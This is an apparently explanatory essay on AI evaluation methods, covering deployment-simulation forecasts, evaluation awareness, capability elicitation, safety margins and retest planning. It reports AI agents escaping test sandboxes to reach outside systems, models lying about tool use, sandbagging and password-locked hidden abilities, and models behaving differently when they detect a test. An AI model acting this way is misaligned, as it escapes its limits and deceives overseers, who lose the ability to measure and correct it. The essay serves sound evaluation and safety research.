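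By Anthropic's account, OpenAI's models had no open connection but exploited a previously unknown flaw to leave the test environment, and they reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents themselves changed one factor, their network access, during the test. A check beforehand would have caught Anthropic's problem but might not have caught OpenAI's, so evaluators also need to monitor what the system reaches while it runs.

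Wrong levels can also occur in tests unrelated to security. *How Far Can an Agent Push?* (2026) describes a live experiment with agents in economic games. The researchers compared the conditions they had delivered with their design and found three mismatches. For 54 minutes, agents that should have sent persuasive messages sent a standard template. One agent's negotiation setting had no effect for about 32 hours, and another rule failed to start for 94 minutes. All three came from the same coding error.

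Mistakes like these usually make a factor look less important than it is. If a tool adds 10 points to a score but is missing from a fifth of the runs labelled "tool on", its measured effect will be 8 points.

### Forecasting failures from past conversations

A test can run exactly as planned and still be a poor guide to real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, present a method that OpenAI developed to narrow this gap. It starts from conversations people have already had with an older model:

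1. Take a random sample of recent conversations, remove details that could identify the users, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet, and add any that matter to the list.
4. Have a grading model count the replies that show each kind of misbehaviour. The resulting rate is the forecast.
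5. After release, count the same behaviours in real conversations, using the same grader and instructions, and compare the two rates.

Because the sample is random, its requests are in roughly their real proportions, as a rate claim requires.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from the periods when GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were in use. They tracked 11 categories of disallowed or harmful content, such as hate, and nine of behaviour such as inventing facts or lying about tool use. Their forecasts for the first three models were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts before its release in March 2026, then improved the method and registered new ones in April. The April forecasts, which are the main ones, came after the release but were still blind, because nobody on the team had looked at the outcomes.

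The main baseline for the simulation was a set of "Challenging Prompts", real messages that had made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI uses these prompts in its ordinary safety tests. When the real rate of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for the Challenging Prompts.

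These percentages represent 12 correct predictions out of 13 for the simulation and 7 for the Challenging Prompts, pooled over three releases. Three of the prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where every model had a failure rate of zero, so the prompts could not indicate a direction. That is a weakness of the prompts, but it accounts for much of the gap. Without extremism, the simulation would be right in 9 of 10 cases and the prompts in 7. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the prompts in 16.

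Forecasts of the actual rates were less reliable. The table gives six of the 20 categories, in failures per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
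| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast of how often GPT-5.4 would do this was 21 times too low. Assuming the same rate as GPT-5.2 would have been wrong by a factor of about three.

The simulation did better than that simple assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, but not on average by the measure the researchers had registered. The rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 11 categories, and the simulation was closer in 8 of those but in only 3 of the other 9. The method therefore helps most when a new model behaves differently from the old one, but an evaluator doesn't know beforehand which behaviours will change.

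To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from its own period of use, so that outdated conversations could not explain any remaining difference from the real rate. Most of the largest errors remained, so the main cause was a mismatch between the simulated environment and the real product. The researchers suspect that the mismatch came from the software they used to generate replies, which they have since changed. They estimate that the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 if the simulation had matched the product perfectly.

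Evaluators outside OpenAI can use public conversations instead. When the researchers repeated the forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. These forecasts are too imprecise to support a claim such as "fewer than 1 in 1,000", but they can separate common failures from rare ones.

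### Tools, new features and rare failures

Replaying a conversation is much harder when the model uses tools. If the new model searches a file that the old one never opened, the log contains no result to return. The evaluator may be unable to rebuild every file, website and account as it was, and letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm they are trying to predict.

Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools' responses. They gave it the original transcript, a copy of the code from the same time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services. To test the simulator, they took records of OpenAI employees working with Codex, showed GPT-5.4 a real continuation and a simulated one, and asked it to pick the real one. GPT-5.4 chose the simulated one 11.6 per cent of the time when the simulator had none of these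 aids and 49.5 per cent when the simulator had all of them, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

This is encouraging, but GPT-5.4 was the judge and had also written the simulated responses, and a stronger model might notice flaws it missed. OpenAI acknowledged in December 2026 that inconsistencies in simulated tool responses can reveal that an environment is artificial and influence the model's behaviour.

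Past conversations also provide little evidence about features that did not exist at the time. For example, a developer cannot tell from last month's logs whether a memory of earlier chats would make the furniture shop's agent mix up customers. A new feature may attract different users too. The ChatGPT sample left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and people who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data for improving its models, so forecasts based on it may not apply to them.

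Simulations can also miss rare failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Developers need adversarial tests to find such failures.

Some failures appear only when people use the system. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the incidents and added monitoring before restoring limited access. By the company's own assessment, better performance on the new tests led to safer behaviour in real use.

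### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises it is being tested. Measurements of it depend heavily on the method. Williams and colleagues used three methods to compare GPT-5.2 transcripts from tests with those from real use.

| Measure | Tests | Real use |
|---|---|---|
| A separate GPT-5.2 call classifies the transcript as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
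| The model's reasoning mentions being tested (alignment tests only) | 1.2–26.8% | 0.018% |
| The model reasons about grading or oversight (alignment tests only) | 61.9–76.0% | 0.12% |

The first measure shows that GPT-5.2 can recognise a test when asked, mostly from obvious signs such as exam-style questions. It doesn't show that the model considers during a task whether it is being tested, or acts differently as a result. On all three measures, the simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of real use.

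Metagaming, as Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) use the term, is a model's reasoning about grading or oversight, whether or not it is actually in a test. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, their joint post with researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, reports that metagaming increased during some of the training meant to make OpenAI's models more capable.

In its December post, OpenAI reported that models with high rates of metagaming respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the models behaved well only because they knew someone was watching.

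Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen published a study on 3 November 2026 that compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations in anonymised Codex records, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. References to being tested appeared in their reasoning in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test cases, compared with 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of real ones.

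The models' beliefs about what the test measured seem to have mattered more than whether they recognised that they were being tested. Models succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time when they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8 per cent of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. A model that expects planted instructions may mistake a genuine warning for one and ignore it.

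These two success rates do not prove that the wrong guess caused the failures, because the cases that misled the models may also have been harder. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could only approximately match tests with real cases and that six models are a small sample.

An experiment on a different behaviour supports their explanation. *HarvestBench* (2026) uses a game in which an agent can run over animals or pay to avoid them. Telling Claude Sonnet 5 that the game was an evaluation lowered the share of animals it killed from 19 to 10 per cent, while telling Claude Haiku 4.5 this had no significant effect. Both models killed fewer than 1 per cent when told that the score depended on the animals.

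OpenAI also found that models with better scores on the warnings test tended to do better in real use. The test is therefore still useful for comparing models, even though it greatly overstates how often they ignore warnings. But the gap between test results and real use was 27 points larger for one model than for another, so two models with similar test scores could rank in the opposite order in real use.

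An evaluator can check whether a model's awareness of being tested affects her results by telling the model in some runs that it is in a test and in others what the test measures. She should repeat the check with each new model, since OpenAI warns that an environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may seem artificial to the next.

### What to record

Other people can repeat these checks only if the evaluator keeps the necessary records. Publishing the harness is a start, but it doesn't show what happened in each run. Where logs contain private information, Kirgis and colleagues suggest removing it or giving independent evaluators controlled access. A record that others can recheck should include:

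- the claim, the date, the exact version of the model and its reasoning effort;
- every instruction the model received, whether from the benchmark, the scaffold or the provider;
- the scaffold's version and settings;
- the tools and network access the evaluator intended, and how she verified what the system could reach before and during the test;
- the limits on tokens, steps, attempts and time, and how many runs reached them;
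- the source of the users' messages, with the dates and exclusions if they came from past conversations;
- which safeguards were on;
- the grader, its instructions and how often people agreed with it;
- how often the model's reasoning mentioned a test, and what it thought the test measured;
- the log of every run, including failed and excluded ones, with the reason for each exclusion.

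## Allowing for tools and methods that come later

A complete record describes a system as it was on the day of the test. A year later, people may run the same model in a better scaffold, give it more compute per task, or train it further. A new scaffold can overturn a conclusion about a model even when the model itself hasn't changed, as Naptime did for GPT-4 Turbo on Meta's buffer overflow tasks.

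*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that a success in a test sets a lower bound on what a system can do, but a failure doesn't set an upper bound. Nobody has a principled way to tell whether a different prompt, tool or round of training would have turned the failure into a success.

### Who controls the changes

How much an evaluator has to allow for depends on where the model runs. A developer that hosts a model on its own servers controls many of the later changes, but it gives up most of that control if it publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the trained network).

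| Later change | Hosted model | Public weights |
|---|---|---|
| Better scaffold | Customers can build one, but the developer sees the traffic | Anyone can build one unseen |
| Further training | Only the kinds the developer offers | Anyone with the hardware can do it |
| More compute per task | The developer sets prices and limits | Limited only by the user's budget |
| Weaker safeguards | The developer decides | Users can remove them |
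| A retest finds a danger | The developer can restrict or withdraw the model | The developer can warn people but can't recall copies |

Test results for a hosted model have to stay valid only until the next test, but results for a model with public weights have to stay valid for as long as people keep copies, which may be much longer than anyone can forecast. Hosting offers less protection if the weights are badly secured. Barnett and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that experts believed determined states could steal the weights of leading models.

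Evaluators can work harder to bring out a model's abilities during the test, leave a margin for abilities they didn't find, or test again when conditions change, and most need to do some of each.

### Getting more out of the model now

METR's elicitation guidelines from 2024 aim to measure what a model could do with a plausible amount of later improvement, without the evaluator having to make every improvement herself. METR recommends giving the model basic training in following instructions and using tools, along with the best available scaffold. The evaluator then improves the system on practice tasks, runs it on separate test tasks, and reads the failed runs to see what went wrong. METR sorts the failures into three kinds:

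- A spurious failure has an easy fix that would work on almost any task. Examples are a bug that cuts off the instructions, a refusal on ethical grounds, and an agent that submits its answer unchecked with most of its budget left.
- A real failure has no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept.
- A tradeoff has a fix that helps here but may do harm elsewhere. An agent that checks every step may run out of tokens on a long task, but it might make more mistakes on other tasks if it checked less.

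The evaluator corrects spurious failures even in the final test. She tries to fix real failures on the practice tasks, but any that remain in the final test count as failures. She may treat tradeoffs as either spurious or real failures.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 40 of 100 test runs, and 20 of its 60 failures are spurious. The raw score is 40 per cent. METR allows the evaluator to count the spurious failures as successes, which gives 60 per cent. The evaluator may instead fix the causes and repeat those 20 runs. If the agent then succeeds half the time, as it did in the other 80, the score is 50 per cent. The 60 per cent figure is the more cautious basis for an inability claim. In a comparison between two models, however, counting spurious failures as successes would favour whichever model refused more often.

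METR called its recommendations informed guesses and had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way. A weakness of the scheme is that new methods can turn a real failure into an easily fixable one. One of the real failures METR listed was the difficulty of compressing what an agent has learned on a long task into the limited text it can keep. By 2026, OpenAI offered this kind of compression, called compaction, as a setting, and it was one of two settings behind GPT-5.6 Sol's higher score on ARC-AGI-3. Evaluators should therefore publish their list of real failures with the score, so that others can see which new methods would justify another test.

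The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* relates the amount of elicitation effort to the attacker, noting that malicious actors differ in elicitation skill, subject knowledge and access to compute. An evaluator concerned about a lone amateur might use a chat window and published prompts, while a well-funded group would call for specialists, a custom scaffold and thousands of attempts. The tools available to each attacker also change over time. A scaffold that takes an expert a month to build this year may be a free download next year, in which case next year's test for the amateur should include it.

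### Finding abilities that someone has hidden

Evaluators usually can't tell how much of a model's ability they have missed, because nobody knows its true ability. Researchers get around this by hiding an ability on purpose and then trying to recover it. *The Elicitation Game* trained models to show an ability only when the prompt contained a password, and used circuit-breaking to make a version that was harder to unlock. According to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), ordinary password-locking trains the model to give wrong answers without the password, while circuit-breaking also trains its internal activity to differ when the password is missing.

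On multiple-choice questions, better prompts recovered the hidden ability from both versions, but steering, which alters the model's internal activity while it runs, did not. On coding tasks, only fine-tuning, a further round of training, recovered the circuit-broken model's ability, so an evaluator who relied on prompts would have missed it. The researchers recommend fine-tuning wherever possible, and found that combining methods seemed to help. Anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are public, but an outside evaluator of a hosted model may not have the training access to do so.

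*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) found that fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to recover a locked ability. Without demonstrations, reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for better answers, often worked too, but it was less reliable.

These results may be too encouraging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that deliberately underperform ("sandbag") because of goals they developed in training or their own reasoning during the test.

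Even successful fine-tuning leaves out some later improvements. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) trained small models on records of a scaffolded model's work, but the scaffolded model still performed much better. They also prove, assuming a widely believed conjecture about computation, that repeated calls with saved information can solve problems that a single pass through a model of fixed depth cannot. A model that writes out long reasoning makes many passes, so the difference may be smaller for current reasoning models. An evaluator should still test the fine-tuned model in a good scaffold.

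Short training can also fail to show what longer training would add. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), short training mostly taught the model to format its answers properly. Its progress seemed to have levelled off, but after 2,000 more steps its accuracy under lenient scoring rose from 30.0 to 40.8 per cent. A plateau after brief fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that the model has reached its limit.

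### How large should the margin be?

A developer can allow for abilities that an evaluation missed by leaving a margin, acting before the measured score reaches the danger level. In 2024, METR tried to estimate how large this margin should be by measuring how far post-training, meaning everything done to a model after its initial training, had raised GPT-4's score. METR gave agents based on GPT-4 195 tasks in programming, research and general problem-solving, with 500,000 tokens for each.

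In a simple scaffold, the raw GPT-4 model succeeded on 5 per cent of the tasks. The version OpenAI released in June 2023, after much more post-training, succeeded on 30 per cent. Replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold produced a gain of about the same size. METR then improved the prompts and tools and added a second model that chose the best of eight possible actions at each step. These changes raised the score to 38 per cent, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

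METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to make a model dramatically more capable once someone has trained it competently for this kind of work. The evidence is thin. Each score had a 95 per cent margin of error of about 6 points, so if the errors were independent, the true gain could be anywhere from zero to about 16 points. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's interface and left out obvious techniques such as training on human demonstrations, so it may have underestimated what others could achieve. The larger gain from OpenAI's work may be an overestimate, because METR spent only a day or two trying to get the raw model to perform well.

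The choice between these figures can decide whether a developer acts. Suppose it will add safeguards to any model that could reach 50 per cent on such a test, and its trained model scores 30. A margin of 8 or 16 points keeps the model below the limit, but a margin of 25 puts it above. METR's results would have supported the smaller margins for a model that already had good post-training, but developers then found new kinds of post-training. OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in late 2024, and *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) credits the data used in post-training with much of the later progress in such models. Nobody can estimate that gain from METR's experiment, because it ended before the new methods existed.

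Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, measured improvements differently, by the increase in training compute that would have the same effect. If a model trained with compute C performs as well with a new technique as a model trained with compute C′ does without it, the technique's compute-equivalent gain is C′ / C. For example, Toolformer, a model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain was more than 20.

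| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost per use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Over 20 on facts, maths and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| LATS, a scaffold that searches through possible actions | Over 10 on a coding benchmark | None | About 80 times |
| A trained checker picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a maths benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times |

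Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues reviewed had gains of more than 5, and some had gains of more than 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent of the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01 per cent. They cite an estimate that the compute used to train GPT-4 cost $50 million, of which 1 per cent would be $500,000 and 0.01 per cent would be $5,000, excluding people's time. Far more groups can therefore afford to improve a leading model than to train one.

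A gain of 20 doesn't mean a developer should treat its model as if it had been trained with 20 times the compute, because many techniques help with only one kind of task, while more training tends to help with most. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and they don't have high confidence in the individual estimates. One of their calculations for a pair of techniques on a maths benchmark gave a gain of 1.2 million, and they considered some estimates from that method implausible. They also relied on papers that introduced new techniques, and such papers may favour techniques that worked. The UK AI Security Institute gives a similar range of 5 to 20, but it cites research only in general terms, so it may be repeating these figures rather than confirming them.

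Later measurements suggest that the right margin depends on how good the original test was. Starace cites a 2025 paper by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored 33 per cent on SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62.2 per cent with a lot. In its 2026 comparison, however, METR found no clear advantage for the companies' scaffolds over its own. A developer that tested with a bare prompt needs a much larger margin than one that spent weeks on a scaffold. It can estimate the remaining gap by giving a second team a fixed time to beat the first team's score, as METR's guidelines also suggest. This gives only a minimum for the gap, because the second team is limited to existing methods.

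Some developers don't publish the size of the safety margin they leave for later improvements. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's safety policy 25 per cent for its treatment of these improvements, because the policy mentioned the uncertainty but not the size of the margin. The policy scored zero for frequency of testing, because it didn't link new tests to increases in effective compute. Without these details, outsiders can't judge whether the margin would last until the next test.

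Barnett and Thiergart object to margins for a more basic reason. A margin works only if a model shows a lesser, measurable ability before it gains a dangerous one. If both appear together, perhaps because of a single new elicitation method, the last test before the change will have given no warning.

### When a test can limit the risk

Retesting shortens the period a margin has to cover. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* sets out when such tests support a claim about what attackers could do. The evaluator replaces the real attackers with a test team at least as capable. If the team can't cause the harm under the conditions of use, the attackers shouldn't be able to either, though each premise of this argument can fail.

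The team has to match the attackers. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone terrorists, who are probably fewer and less skilled. That is plausible, but the time that users spend attacking a popular product can add up to a lot. In eight 40-hour weeks, 100 contractors work 32,000 hours. If a product has 10 million users and one in 10,000 spends 40 hours trying to misuse it, those users spend 40,000 hours. Most of them will repeat one another's attempts, but only one has to find a working method and publish it. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably outperform amateurs but perhaps not states, whose abilities are largely secret.

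Evaluators can compensate with access that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training. They lose that advantage if the weights leak or the developer publishes them.

The conditions also have to stay the same. Redwood Research acknowledges that no team can match all the researchers who might improve a public model over its lifetime. For a hosted model, it proposes treating a changing deployment as a series of fixed ones and testing each in turn. The team can use newly published methods in each test, so it keeps up with attackers from one test to the next. This works only if the developer can act on a bad result. Attackers can also use a new scaffold on the day it appears, while a retest may take weeks, so the margin has to cover that delay.

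Another premise is that the model doesn't sandbag, or deliberately underperform. Fine-tuning on dangerous tasks may remove sandbagging, but only if the model also sandbags on the training tasks. Redwood Research gives the example of ten dangerous tasks split at random into five for training and five for testing. If the only task on secret cooperation between models falls in the test half, and the model sandbags only on that task, training would not remove the sandbagging. Human demonstrations may not help either, because a model's best strategy can differ from a person's.

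When Redwood Research published the argument, its author thought models weren't yet capable of such selective sandbagging. Models now reason about tests more often, so a developer can't apply that judgement to a new model without checking it.

Finally, the test task has to resemble the real harm. If a simulated company network leaves out the weakest part of the real one, a team's failure to break into the simulation shows little about whether it could break into the real network.

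Barnett and Thiergart's position is fairly close to this argument, although they deny that tests can set upper bounds, which seems to contradict it. They accept that, for misuse, evaluators need to consider only what people could get the model to do, not everything it could possibly do. Their main doubt is whether current evaluators are good enough to find this out. They see no comparable limit for a model that acts on its own goals, because it might use abilities that no human team knows how to bring out.

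### What the EU code asks for

European rules now include parts of this approach. The EU's AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives them one way to comply. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers may choose another way, and enforcement was set to begin on 2 August 2026.

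According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the code's section on elicitation requires methods that are at least state of the art. These methods must match both the abilities of people who might misuse the model and the context in which the developer expects people to use it. Examples include changing the compute budget, scaffold, tools, prompts and fine-tuning. A developer that tests only its own product's settings would match the expected context but could fail to match the abilities of people who might misuse the model.

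The Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* also reports that, under the code, monitoring after release should feed back into the risk analysis. It describes an exemption from independent external evaluation for a model judged "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply, based partly on comparable benchmark performance. That comparison could mislead if the benchmarks leave out tools. Two models can look equally safe until someone gives them a better scaffold, as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo did on the buffer overflow tasks before Naptime.

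### Old results that stay in use

Retesting by developers doesn't update results that others have already published. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education, science and other fields. It measured how far the tested models were behind the best available at the time, using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). This index combines results from many benchmarks into one scale, on which GPT-5 scores 150.

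Each paper's gap is the ECI of the best model available on the day of the test minus the ECI of the strongest model the paper tested. The median gap was 10.45 points among the 12,668 papers for which it could be calculated (the study's abstract gives an earlier figure of 10.85). This is larger than the 7.9-point difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, so the typical paper tested a model well behind the best.

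The size of the gap depends heavily on when the tests took place, but only 18.4 per cent of the papers with usable full text gave a date. For the others, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication.

| Date used for the test | Median gap in ECI points |
|---|---|
| Publication date, if the paper gives no other | 14.84 |
| 180 days earlier, if the paper gives no other | 10.45 |
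| 365 days earlier, if the paper gives no other | 3.83 |
| Only the 746 usable papers that give a date | 3.52 |

The last figure does not rely on the assumption, but it may not represent the whole literature, because papers in some fields stated a date much more often than others (papers in medicine more than papers on coding, for instance). There is good evidence that researchers usually test models that are behind the best available, but much weaker evidence that the typical gap is 10 points.

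Gringras and Salahshoor call the wider problem the "publication elicitation gap", but the ECI figure covers only the choice of model. By that measure, a paper that tests GPT-4o with a bare prompt has the same gap as one that gives it tools and a good scaffold. They counted missing information about settings separately, in the 4,766 papers whose full text they could retrieve. Among papers whose models could use tools, 5.6 per cent reported whether the models had access to them. Starace and others have cited 4,766 as the size of the whole audit.

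In the audit, an estimated 52.5 per cent of abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general rather than the model tested. This suggests that many readers couldn't tell whether to expect a newer model to change a paper's conclusion, though the audit doesn't show that any conclusion would change. A result is easier to keep up to date if the evaluator states which later changes would make it unreliable.

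### A retest plan for the furniture shop

Suppose the furniture shop launches its customer-service agent, which runs on another company's hosted model. The shop wants to keep making its rate claim of fewer than 1 misdirected email in 1,000 conversations. It also makes a safeguard claim that a skilled outsider given 40 hours can't get an email past the check on recipients.

The 3,000 clean conversations in the original plan would only just support the rate claim, so the shop runs 6,000. If none fail, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 / 6,000, or 1 in 2,000, so the true rate could double before the claim became false. The shop then decides in advance how it will respond to each later change.

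| Change | Retest the rate? | Retest the safeguard? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop switches to a new version of the model | Yes | Yes | Any part of the agent's behaviour could change |
| The scaffold shortens long conversations differently | Yes | Yes | The agent could lose track of who the customer is, and an attacker could exploit that |
| The agent gains a memory of earlier conversations | Yes | Yes | It could mix up customers, or keep an attacker's instructions for later |
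| The shop doubles the limit on steps per request | Only if ordinary requests often reach the limit | Yes | An attacker gets more tries per request |
| Someone publishes a new way to hide instructions in a file | No | Yes | Ordinary customers won't use it, but attackers can copy it |
| Customers' own AI agents reach 5 per cent of conversations | Yes | No | The mix of ordinary users has changed, but attackers could already use agents |
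| The model's weights leak | No | Yes | Attackers can practise on their own copy |
| A different model tops a leaderboard | No | No | The shop doesn't use it |
| The chat window changes colour | No | No | Nobody can say how it would affect who receives an email |
| Six months pass with no other trigger | No, if the live count below is working | Yes | Attackers improve even when the product stays the same |

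The shop should run the tests for its own changes before customers get them. The provider might also update the model without notice, so the shop should use a fixed version if the provider offers one. Otherwise, it can run the same 300 conversations every week. If none fail, that rules out only failure rates above about 1 per cent, so the weekly run would catch a badly broken agent but wouldn't show that the claim of 1 in 1,000 still holds.

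Real conversations are a better check on gradual changes. If the shop handles 20,000 a month, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce about 20 misdirected emails. Staff can look for them in complaints and in a random sample of sent messages, and use the sample to estimate how many the complaints miss. This count also reflects unannounced changes, such as more customers writing on behalf of relatives. It can't replace a test before a planned change, because it finds a mistake only after someone's details have gone to a stranger.

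If the shop ran a model with public weights on its own servers, the provider could not change it without notice, and the weekly test would matter less. But attackers could study an identical copy from the first day, so the original safeguard test should include people who have practised on one.

The plan also has to cover failed retests. The shop should keep the old version running until the new one passes. If the provider withdraws the old version first, the shop can turn off the agent's email tool and have staff send the messages until a version passes.
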